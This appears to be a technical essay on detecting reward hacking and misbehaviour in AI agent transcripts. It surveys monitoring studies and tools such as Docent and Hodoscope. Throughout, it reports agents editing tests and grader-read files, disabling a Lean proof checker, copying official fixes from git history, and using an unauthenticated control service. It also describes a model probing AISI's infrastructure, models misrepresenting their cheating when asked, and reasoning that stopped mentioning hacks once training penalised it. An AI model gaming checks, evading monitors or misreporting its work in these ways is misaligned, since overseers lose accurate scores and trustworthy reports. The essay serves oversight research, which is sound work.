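Zheng and colleagues drew 456 transcripts from more than 31,000 public runs, and their annotators found reward hacking in 314 of the 456. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the session and the median first success at 76 percent, after a good deal of legitimate work. In 110 cases, one step made the hack possible and a separate step affected the score. The two steps were of different kinds in 106 of those cases. For example, an agent would gain control of a protected file, and the grader would later read the score from it. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more ground, but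 this could miss hacks that happen in between.

If a session fits in the reviewer's context, it is safer for the reviewer to read the whole session. AISI's cheating monitor reads whole sessions and also labels single actions. If the session doesn't fit, the reviewer of each piece can update a running list of every file the agent downloaded, created or changed, and pass it to the next reviewer. In the telecom case, the list would show the third reviewer where the data file came from.

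BenchShield divides the material by question instead of by time. One AI auditor gets the submitted files, another the outside connections, and another the data that entered the grader. A further auditor combines the views. This division can also leave an auditor without the relevant evidence. In one run, the agent was asked to write a program for grading mathematics answers, and its program looked up the expected verdict in the memory of whatever program was calling it. The auditor responsible for protected files received no events from that run because the agent had written only the files it was supposed to write. The auditor that read the submitted program caught the lookup.

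### A test with the transcript alone

A complete transcript may still not settle whether an agent cheated. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task description, the transcript and the score, and asked it for a yes-or-no verdict with reasons. They sampled 40 transcripts from 26 tasks and ran the model three times on each. Its verdicts were right 36.4 percent of the time, plus or minus 4.4 points. When they took the majority verdict for each transcript, the model missed 65 percent of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones.

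They conclude that the transcript alone doesn't carry enough signal, but that wouldn't explain why the judge did worse than chance. A judge that guesses at random has error rates that add up to 100 percent, however often it says yes. Here they add up to 127.5 percent, so something was biasing the verdicts toward the wrong answer. The judge may have defined reward hacking differently from the annotators, who counted failed attempts, and not flagged attempts that scored zero. It may also have suspected honest agents that looked around in badly protected environments.

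The sample size is also in doubt. Rates of 65 and 62.5 percent aren't possible if the hacks and honest runs total 40 transcripts, but they fit 26 of 40 hacks and 25 of 40 honest runs.

AI judges have done far better elsewhere. In *Truthgate* (2026), one caught all 55 cheats on impossible coding tasks and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 other sessions. The 36.4 percent is therefore better treated as evidence that some hacks depend on machinery the transcript doesn't cover than as an estimate of how well reviewers do in general.

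With records of that machinery, BenchShield was right about 96 percent of the runs on which it gave a verdict. It abstained on 18 of 144 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 84 percent. The comparison with the transcript-only judge is also uneven, because that judge had to give a verdict on every run, and because 34 of BenchShield's runs just executed the benchmark's reference solution.

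### What the other records would have added

A transcript shows what the agent tried to do, and reviewers can check the grader's source code to see which attempts could have affected the result. One agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program included a function that rewrote the robot's description file so that the parts weighed almost nothing, after which nearly any movement would pass. The agent later corrected how the function located the file, in an edit that looks like a routine bug fix on its own. During the session, the agent touched little except its own program. The tampering happened afterwards, when the grader ran that program with access to the file.

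The grader's source can also show that an attempt was harmless. In one task, an agent had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The agent tried to edit stored build files and also switched off part of the proof checker from within its own source code. The grader rebuilt the project from the submitted source, so the attempt to edit the build files had no effect, but switching off part of the checker earned full marks.

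The outcome record, which holds the grader's output and the source of the reported score, shows whether an attempt affected the score. On a task based on the game Civilization VI, an agent found that the service controlling its container accepted commands without a password. It used the service to place an answer in a protected folder and then read the file back. In the transcript this looks like success, but the grader rejected the file and gave a score of zero. The benchmark score was sound, but a safety team would still want to know that the agent had bypassed a restriction.

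The environment's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed: which files the designers put on the machine, what the agent had permission to change, and whether it could reach the internet. In the telecom task, the rules allowed internet access but put the published answers off limits. Having internet access doesn't prove that an agent used those answers, since another agent on the same task earned full marks by working from the records. Configuration files can also be incomplete. No file in the Civilization task mentioned the control service, because it belonged to the platform the benchmark ran on.

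The human annotators needed these records too. In 43 percent of cases, they couldn't match the hack to any weakness on their list. About half of their notes on those cases describe an agent relying on something the grader didn't account for. The annotators could settle such cases only because they still had the score records and the grader's output.

Ordinary coding work has no grader, but build logs, test settings and the final state of the repository can play much the same part.

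### AISI's cheating study

A reviewer could also try asking the agent or reading its reasoning. AISI's July 2026 study tested both on capture-the-flag security puzzles. Each task had a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal that went outside the scope or broke the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive.

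AISI revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. AISI published neither the false positive rate nor the miss rate. It describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases, but they are lower bounds only if the remaining false positives are fewer than the misses. Because people had found all the test examples, the test also gives little information about how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people had overlooked.

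The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt (%) | AISI had full access to its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 | Yes |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs. With samples of that size, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The monitor also had less to read for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the figures may understate their true rates by more than they do for the other models.

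The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer, sometimes combining methods in one session. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, as did the separate incident later in July.

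*Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that models cheated at higher rates on tasks from Cybench, a public set of similar puzzles. Without instructions against cheating, 21 of 22 models cheated, and 37.1 percent of all passes involved cheating. The lack of instructions probably explains part of the difference.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often they described the action but presented it as allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be honest misunderstanding, so a model's self-report is weak evidence even when the model isn't hiding anything.

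The models' chain of thought was not much more help, because it often didn't discuss the cheating. Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that the monitor flagged. In other sessions, a model considered whether its plan would be cheating and then went ahead.

Agents sometimes disclose their cheating. In *Truthgate*, the final report disclosed the cheat in all 46 cases that a person checked for this, and a judge reading only the reports did as well as one with the full record. But those tasks were impossible to solve honestly, and an agent that tells the user about a contradictory test may have no reason to hide its cheating. A reviewer can't know in advance whether an agent will disclose its cheating or hide it.

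### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without writing about it.

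Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, features of solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

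Suppose the 26 percent increase applies directly to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 appeared in the model's reasoning and about 11 did not. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which about 80 would appear in the reasoning and about 46 would not. A reviewer that relied on the reasoning would report a drop of about 10 percent in hacks, even though the total rose by 26 percent.

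In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the difference, though the evidence is one comparison between small runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone reviewing another company's agent usually can't find out whether its developer avoided such penalties.

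### Weighing actions against narration

Google could count the silent hacks only because it also looked at the solutions. A reviewer can likewise check what the agent wrote in its chain of thought, summaries and closing message against its tool calls, which show what it did. In the invented example of the shop's rounding bug, the agent's closing message reported a passing test suite, and only its edit to the test file showed why the suite passed.

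Actions can mislead too. An agent can write a script that prints "all tests passed", and the output will look like any other test result. Records from outside the agent's control, such as the grader's log or a fresh run of the original tests, are stronger evidence than output from a program the agent wrote. Code comments are also narration, and agents can be surprisingly frank in them. In the robot task, the agent commented that its function made the robot's description "checker-friendly".

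Reasoning still helps a reviewer considerably when the transcript includes it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a monitor that read the chain of thought was much better at catching reward hacking in coding than one that saw only actions and outputs. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, help separate a deliberate shortcut from a mistake, and direct the reviewer to a few suspicious lines in a large code change. The reviewer should therefore give a lot of weight to a stated intention to cheat, but little to the absence of one or to an innocent explanation.

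A persuasive explanation can even make a reviewer worse. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. To guard against this, a reviewer can judge the actions first with the reasoning hidden, then again with everything visible. A person can then look at the sessions where the two verdicts differ. This doubles the reading, but it prevents the agent's explanation from replacing the evidence unnoticed. It may also stay useful longer than a method that depends on candid reasoning, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

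## Searching sessions without a list of known failures

In an open-ended review, a reviewer reads the complete records without a rubric and describes what the agent did in each session. Someone then looks for patterns in the descriptions. The published methods differ mainly in how they select which parts of a session to describe, and that selection limits what they can find.

### From session notes to named groups

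A reviewer reads each transcript and writes short notes on what happened, citing the relevant actions. A model then groups similar notes and gives each group a name and a one-sentence definition. Finally, a person opens several sessions from each group and checks whether the notes are accurate and the name fits.

Here are five invented notes, each from a different session:

1. The agent couldn't reach the test database. It marked three database tests as skipped and reported that the suite passes.
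2. The import script crashed on 40 malformed rows. The agent made the script discard any row that causes an error and reported that the import works.
3. The agent looked for a settings file in four wrong folders, found the right one in the documentation, and finished the task.
4. The type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, reported 12 errors. The agent switched it off for that file and reported a clean check.
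5. The agent called a command that the machine didn't have, tried two substitutes, then installed the command and finished the task.

A model might group notes 1, 2 and 4 as "silences an error and reports success", even though nobody had asked about silenced errors. It might group notes 3 and 5 as "loses time finding its way around the machine". This second behavior is harmless, but knowing about it is useful because an engineer can install the missing command and tell the agent where the settings file is.

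The person then opens session 4 and sees that the user had asked the agent to switch off the checker because another program generates that file. This was missing from the note. The person removes session 4 from the group and adds "without the user's permission" to the definition.

The result depends heavily on the notes. If the reviewer had written "got the test suite to pass" for session 1, the model would have grouped that note with ordinary successes, and probably nobody would have opened the session. The model also needs instructions on what kind of similarity matters. If it grouped the notes by subject, it would put notes 1 and 2 together because both are about data, and put the note about the silenced type checker in another group.

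### Docent

Transluce's tool Docent automates much of this search. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) describes a first version that summarized each transcript, including mistakes and unexpected moments. A user could then type a question, and a model would check every transcript against it and briefly explain each match. A large model proposed groups for these explanations, and a smaller one sorted the explanations into them. The groups therefore covered only what matched the user's question.

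Docent's best-known result is now mostly of historical interest. On InterCode, a set of 79 beginner-level security puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a solve rate of 68.6 percent. Using Docent, Meng and colleagues found that the agent kept calling programs that the test machine lacked. After they installed those programs, the rate rose to 78 percent. They attribute the gain to the added packages, but their detailed account shows that they also turned on network access, so the packages may not explain all of it. The agent still never solved 11 tasks, and the team found by hand that four of these were broken.

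Docent also let users change something in a session and resume the agent from that point, which helps test explanations of the agent's behavior. For example, Claude refused a request in AgentHarm after seeing the revealing file path, but it did not refuse after the team removed the telltale words.

Some searches began with only a vague suspicion. The team wondered whether GPT-4o ever got off track, so they asked Docent whether the agent had done anything "completely irrelevant to the task". The search returned ten examples. In one, the model had begun writing about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures, a behavior nobody would have written a rule to detect. Another search, for unintended shortcuts on the Cybench puzzles, found a task whose answer was in a configuration file. When the team removed the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the task in ten further attempts.

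In these cases, the user had to suspect a broad kind of trouble but didn't need to know what form it would take. A search like this can find a known kind of behavior in a new form. It is less likely to find a kind that no question covers, although one might appear in the automatic summaries. Meng and colleagues warn that the summaries often contain false positives.

Transluce now describes two main uses for Docent: exploring transcripts for new behaviors and building judges that count known ones. For exploration, Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes how a coding agent can investigate a whole collection of transcripts. In its example, the user asks for "actionable, prevalent failure modes". A judge identifies the main failures in each transcript, and the agent clusters them, then divides each cluster into smaller ones until they are specific enough to act on.

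The user doesn't have to name a failure in advance, but does have to explain what counts as one. If "failure" means a low score, the search will skip sessions in which the agent cheated successfully. Asking for prevalent failures steers the search away from failures that happen once in a thousand sessions.

A search can also start from a gap in scores. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that includes a summary of Transluce's work, describes an investigation into why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. Transluce used Docent to trace the drop to time-outs, which affected 49 percent of the newer model's runs and 29 percent of the older one's. Transluce knew about the drop before the search began, but did not know its cause.

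### What Analysis Plans add

A coding agent that analyzes transcripts may misread the data or pick examples that fit its conclusions, and the final report won't show these mistakes. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a way to make the agent's method visible by having it write the analysis as a series of steps. Query steps select and count records with database commands, and reading steps have a model read the selected records. The user can inspect the plan and require approval before any reading step runs.

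For a search without preset categories, a query might select 100 transcripts. A model reads them one at a time and describes what it finds in each. A second query collects the 100 descriptions, and a final reading step groups them in a single call. If the user changes only this last step, Docent reuses the earlier results.

In a demonstration, Transluce found cheating in about 15 minutes on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to GitHub projects. The plan shows that GPT-5.5 read 200 successful runs using a prompt that defined suspicious behavior, so readers can tell that the search excluded failed attempts to cheat. They can't tell from the plan whether GPT-5.5 overlooked a cheat in one of those runs. According to Transluce, each step can cite only the items it received directly, so a step that groups descriptions can cite the descriptions but not the transcripts behind them.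 A person has to go back through the plan to check the original session.

Analysis Plans therefore make a search easier to check and repeat, but they don't change what prompts it. The SWE-rebench demonstration, for example, began with a request to look for cheating.

### From a vague concern to a rubric

Docent can also turn a user's loose description of a behavior into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains that behavior. Experts can then correct the rubric. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear.

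Transluce followed a similar process in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the study of real coding sessions that Rogero cites. The researchers began with a blog post about coding agents' misbehavior by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They looked for ways agents create a false impression of success, read individual sessions, and chose to measure overstated success ("overselling") and unauthorized weakening of checks ("monitor evasion").

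The researchers gave Claude Fable a plain description of each behavior, some annotated transcripts, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviors. Claude drafted the new rubrics, which they revised by hand and tried on 100 random sessions. The revised rubrics cover cases that the plain descriptions leave unclear. For example, admitting a mistake later doesn't cancel an earlier false claim, and a caveat counts only if it names specifically what the agent didn't check.

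The final judge read 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. It could find new examples of overselling and monitor evasion, but people had chosen both behaviors in advance. Transluce also seems to regard discovery as unfinished. In its essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* (2026), it says the field still needs to develop tools that find new behaviors and bring them to people's attention.

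### Worsening mood as a signal

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to decide which conversations to examine. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain the change, and quoted their evidence. Models then clustered the problems to find common themes. The study used only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

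Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful signal, but relying on it could still miss most violations. Sheahan doesn't give the actual rates, but suppose that mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. If the judges reviewed only the 1,000 conversations, they could find 20 violations but would miss the other 90.

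In one of the problems, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed entire rows, and didn't ask for confirmation or suggest a backup. The user ran the macro and complained that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan points out that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the complaint.

Looking at a user's mood can also reveal a problem by accident. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card. The judge mistook the distress in the message for the user's own and flagged the conversation, then recognized a possible romance scam.

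The judges had no list of failure modes, but they did have the general idea of misalignment to guide them. To check the method, Sheahan compared the clusters for different models and found that the clusters matched well-known differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is good evidence that the judges pick up real differences, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown ones, because users had already noticed these.

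On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 outperformed o3, which outperformed o1. The stronger judges estimated severity more accurately and had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Most of the gain came from finding more of the real cases. Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, wasn't capable enough for this kind of review. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, so they may do even better. However, the test set contained a larger share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so precision would be lower in practice. The test set also can't measure how often judges miss problems that the experts didn't recognize.

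### What could replace the user's reaction in a coding session

All of this evidence comes from chats. A coding agent's user may type one request and come back an hour later, and some agents run with no user present. In the invented billing session, the agent said all the tests passed, so the user had reason to be pleased. Any complaint about the missing cent would come later, outside the transcript.

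A user's actions may be more informative than their tone. A reviewer could look for sessions in which the user interrupted the agent, repeated an instruction or undid its edits. Later events could also help, such as a failed build, a reopened bug report, or a colleague reversing the agent's change, but the reviewer can use these only if the record links each change in the repository to the session that produced it. In sessions without a user, a run of tool errors or a blocked command could point to a session worth reading.

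In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a more direct signal, the "Like" and "Dislike" buttons in the coding assistant that Meta's developers use. They read hundreds of disliked sessions and sorted the problems into three classes: departing from the user's request, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly misusing tools. They then built AI classifiers for these problems and ran them on about 42,800 sessions sampled from five weeks of ordinary use.

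| Problem | Sessions flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0 |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0 |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6 |
| Loops | 5.2 |
| At least one of these | 29.2 |

The researchers required their classifiers to have a precision of at least 80 percent. At exactly 80 percent, the classifiers would have caught a real problem in about 23 percent of sessions and missed one in an unknown number of others.

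Wink, the system built on these classifiers, also sends corrections to an agent while it works. In a 15-day trial, engineers intervened 4.2 percent less often per session when Wink was on. Meta already counts these interventions, so it could use them to choose sessions for open-ended review.

The problems on this list irritate developers as they happen. The list has no category for agents falsely reporting success, and a developer who believes such a report has no reason to press "Dislike". Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only the most prevalent kinds of misbehavior, and that Wink's effect on other kinds is unknown.

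Even a user's visible reaction can be hard to interpret. In Transluce's coding sessions, some users withdrew their complaints, and some sessions ended early. One agent repeatedly overrode the protections on a project's main branch, and the user responded by asking it to commit more changes. The user may have been happy to skip the usual process, or may not have noticed the overrides.

### Building categories from the transcripts

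A reviewer can also derive categories from a random sample, without a starting signal. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates grounded theory, a method social scientists have used since the 1960s. Researchers using this method label incidents in their material, group the labels into categories, and keep revising the categories as they read more. They stop at "saturation", when new material no longer adds anything important.

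The automated version, AutoTraceGT, works in rounds of 30 transcripts:

1. A model reads each transcript in pieces of 50 messages, keeping a running memo. It labels incidents in two to five words and attaches a location and a short quote.
2. A second model groups the round's labels into categories.
3. A third compares these categories with the existing codebook and decides whether to add each one, merge it with another, split it or flag it.
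4. The process stops when additions make up less than 20 percent of the third model's decisions in two consecutive rounds. Another model then writes an overall account of the agents' behavior.

Lu and colleagues compared the codebooks with lists of failures that experts had compiled for ALFWorld (simulated household chores), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping). GPT-5 judged whether the categories matched. The last column shows results for a model that built its categories in a single pass over as many transcripts as it could read at once.

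| Tasks | Experts' categories | AutoTraceGT's categories | Experts' categories recovered (%) | Recovered in a single pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9 | 63.6 |

The exact percentages are a little doubtful, since 75 percent of 15 categories is 11.25, which isn't a whole number. The matching seems reasonable, though. Two graduate students checked 100 pairs of categories and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their kappas with GPT-5 were 0.66 and 0.76, and they accepted more matches than it did.

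The students also examined 17 of AutoTraceGT's categories that didn't match anything on the experts' lists. They judged all 17 to be real behaviors and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one GAIA category, for example, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. This is the best evidence among these studies that a model can find patterns missing from a human list, though some of the patterns may be finer divisions of what the experts had already seen. On WebShop, the experts had a general label for inefficient plans, while AutoTraceGT separately identified agents that alternated between turning pages and starting over.

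None of the three comparisons involved coding. Lu and colleagues also ran AutoTraceGT on sessions from SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs, but had no expert list to compare with the results. Successful agents tended to reproduce a bug before editing the code, while unsuccessful ones often made broad rewrites or relied on unchecked assumptions. The sessions were labeled only as successes or failures, so if an agent passed by weakening a test, AutoTraceGT could record that as something successful agents do.

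The codebooks were fairly stable. Lu and colleagues measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same content. Codebooks that the same model produced from different transcripts of the same kind of task averaged 0.92. The median was 0.79 when the model or the task differed. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Different models produced overlapping categories for a given set of tasks, but all four models in the main tests came from OpenAI. In a smaller test on the SWE-agent sessions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash typically produced 11 categories, while one GPT-5-mini codebook for the same collection had 20. Agreement between models doesn't show that a codebook is complete, because the models may all miss the same behavior.

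The stopping rule makes rare behavior easy to miss. A GPT-5-mini codebook for the SWE-agent collection took six rounds, or about 180 of the 2,000 sessions. If a behavior occurs in one session in a thousand, the chance that it appears in the sample at all is

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16 percent

Even if an unanticipated behavior does appear, it may not get its own category, because AutoTraceGT's instructions favor merging. A category called "edit application errors" began with 9 examples and had 84 by its tenth version, after absorbing ten proposed categories. Merging keeps the codebook short, but an unusual edit could easily be overlooked among 84 ordinary mistakes. When Lu and colleagues gave adding and merging equal weight, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20.

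### A codebook built from published papers

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, also used grounded theory, but people did most of the work, and the material was 565 descriptions of agent behavior collected from research papers. They started from an existing theory of how language agents work. With help from a model, six of the researchers reviewed the descriptions and organized them into 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, with 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories. A separate tool applies these labels to transcripts.

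Two researchers then independently labeled 20 new sentences. Their kappa was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the subtypes, and a model's kappa with one of them was 0.74 and 0.71, respectively. The test was small, and the sentences came from papers, which are easier to read than an agent's raw output. Gao and colleagues also checked whether three annotator models ranked the actions consistently. They consider the labels good enough to compare agents' broad profiles, but say the finer categories need more validation before use in diagnosis.

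The finer labels did suggest one pattern. An agent working on a bug in the Django web framework said that its change was successful and that testing it would be prudent, noted that it couldn't run a server, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues called this "submit anyway, without verifying". When they looked for a similar sequence in other sessions, they found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

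The tool can propose new subtypes and finer categories when none of the existing ones fit. But shared labels for normal activities may not separate good behavior from bad. An agent that repairs a function and one that weakens a test have both edited a file and run the tests. The labels can make a suspicious sequence easier to see, but someone still has to recognize why it matters.

### What reviewers leave out of their notes

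All of these methods rely on a judgment about what is notable before they group anything. A Docent user makes that judgment by writing a question, a developer makes it by pressing "Dislike", and Gao and colleagues relied on what other researchers had chosen to describe. AutoTraceGT comes closest to leaving the judgment to the model, but it still has the model look for recurring patterns instead of listing every action.

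Suppose agents weaken a test in 10 of 1,000 sessions, and the reviewer mentions it one time in five. The reviewer would write two notes about it, probably too few to form a group. If the omissions are random, reading 10,000 sessions would produce about 20 notes, which might be enough. Reading more sessions won't help if the reviewer treats the behavior as normal, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it described a search for the official fix as a routine step.

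Things the agent failed to do are especially easy to leave out. Transluce's researchers found that large models could detect "lying by omission", for example when an agent said a change was ready without running the required reviews. But this was difficult because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. Partly for this reason, the researchers decided not to measure laziness.

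NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that reviewer models performed best when given concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. Such examples help a reviewer count a known behavior, but in an open search they steer it toward behaviors people have already seen.

A safer approach is to have the reviewer record certain facts about every session before judging any of them. These could include which tests the agent changed, which checks it skipped, and where it got its information. A list of facts also reflects someone's expectations, but it is much broader than a list of offenses. People can then compare the notes with a random sample of full transcripts to estimate roughly how much the reviewer leaves out. Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one group of sessions than in another, rather than asking the model what is notable.

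## Finding unusual behavior by comparing groups of sessions

Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a single command, `git log`, from a SWE-bench session in which IQuest-Coder-V1 had used it to list the repository's past changes and get the official fix. Opus described this search of the version history as routine. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Opus may have needed a description of the exploit because too few people had written about it for the model to have learned it in training.

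The test was hard because programmers run `git log` all the time and Opus didn't have the rest of the session. But the action stands out when sessions from different models are compared, because IQuest-Coder-V1 searched the history far more than other models did on the same benchmark. Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues released in early 2026, looks for such differences between groups of sessions and points a person to them.

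### From actions to a map

Hodoscope splits each session into actions, and a model (GPT-5.2 by default) summarizes every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose. The model is instructed to leave out file paths and the names of libraries and functions, and never to describe a failed action as a success. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". The same command in another project should get nearly the same summary, so that actions group by behavior instead of by project.

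A reviewer writing open-ended notes can leave out an action it considers normal. Hodoscope summarizes every action, so it doesn't leave out a weakened test, but a bland summary can still hide it. If the model described the edit in the billing session as "updated a test to match new behavior", the action would end up among legitimate test updates. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the summarization instructions using 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved reward hacking.

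An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called t-SNE uses these lists to plot the actions as points on a flat map, with similar actions close together. A large group could dominate the layout, so Hodoscope adds copies of points from the smaller groups, then discards the copies before measuring anything.

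### Measuring what sets a group apart

To estimate how densely a group's actions fill each part of the map, Hodoscope places a small bell-shaped hill over every point and averages the hills within the group. Because it takes an average, a group doesn't look denser just because it has more actions. The density gap at a point *p* is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups:

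*D*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − [*f*₁(*p*) + … + *f*ₖ₋₁(*p*)] / (*k* − 1)

Here *f* is the density of the group being examined, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ₋₁ are the densities of the other groups, and *k* is the total number of groups. The map is red where the gap is positive and blue where it is negative. A person clicks on points in the red areas to read the summaries and the original actions.

Hodoscope can also rank a group's actions for reading. It starts with the action that has the largest gap. After that, it always picks the action with the highest score:

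score(*i*) = *w*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)

The weight *w*(*i*) rises with the gap, from 0 to 0.1 for negative gaps and from 0.1 to 1 for positive ones. *d*(*i*) is the distance from action *i* to the nearest action already on the list. The ranking therefore favors behavior typical of the group, without repeatedly showing the person the same behavior.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, have worked on the same tasks, and the gaps for A's actions range from −0.08 to 0.27. Four of those actions might look like this:

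| A's action | Density in A | Density in B | Density in C | Gap | Weight | Distance from first pick | Score for second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists past changes | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.00 | First pick | n/a |
| Opens an old change | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Rewrites a test | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Runs the tests | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

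For the rewritten test, the gap is 0.10 − (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.09, and the weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09/0.27 = 0.40. The rewritten test becomes the second pick because opening an old change, which has a larger gap, is almost the same behavior as the first pick.

Zhong and colleagues recommend that human reviewers use the map rather than the ranked list. Their software can group sessions by any field in the record, such as the model, the task or the score.

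### The flaw in Commit0

In *Commit0* (2024), agents rewrite the missing code of 54 Python libraries from a written specification and the tests. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent project, uses the benchmark in its public ranking of models. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the flaw came from giving agents each library's full version history.

Zhong and colleagues compared the sessions of 15 models from that ranking. On the map, a cluster of version-history commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. They opened a few of the actions and saw that the agent was finding the original code and copying it. By a later count, 163 of the model's 940 actions used the history in this way. OpenHands fixed the flaw by giving agents only the latest version of each repository, and then reran the models:

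| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Run time before (seconds) | Run time after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 826 | 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5 | 50.0 | 838 | 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2 | 18.8 | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8 | 6.2 | 2,314 | 2,921 |

There is strong evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 copied code. Its transcripts show the copying, and once it had to write the code itself, its score fell by more than half and it took nearly four times as long.

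Zhong and colleagues say the flaw inflated the scores of at least five models, but the evidence is weaker for the four other than MiniMax-M2.5. Every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that OpenHands used 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while each of the others lost only two, which could partly be chance. DeepSeek's model even got faster after the fix. Neubig is more cautious and says the smaller drops suggest some use of the history. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a shorter account by the tool's developers, reports that Claude Opus also copied from the history but gives no scores for it.

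### Two exploits that were already known

In the other two investigations, Zhong and colleagues checked whether Hodoscope would have led people to cheating that others had already found. On *ImpossibleBench*, where an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original versions. The impossible tasks had separate clusters for changing tests, adding special cases, and keeping hidden state to pass the tests. The reviewers had to read 12 actions to identify all of these, the most in any of the three investigations.

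IQuest-Coder-V1 was compared with four other models on SWE-bench. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions involved `git log`, but these formed a visible cluster that a person could identify within minutes.

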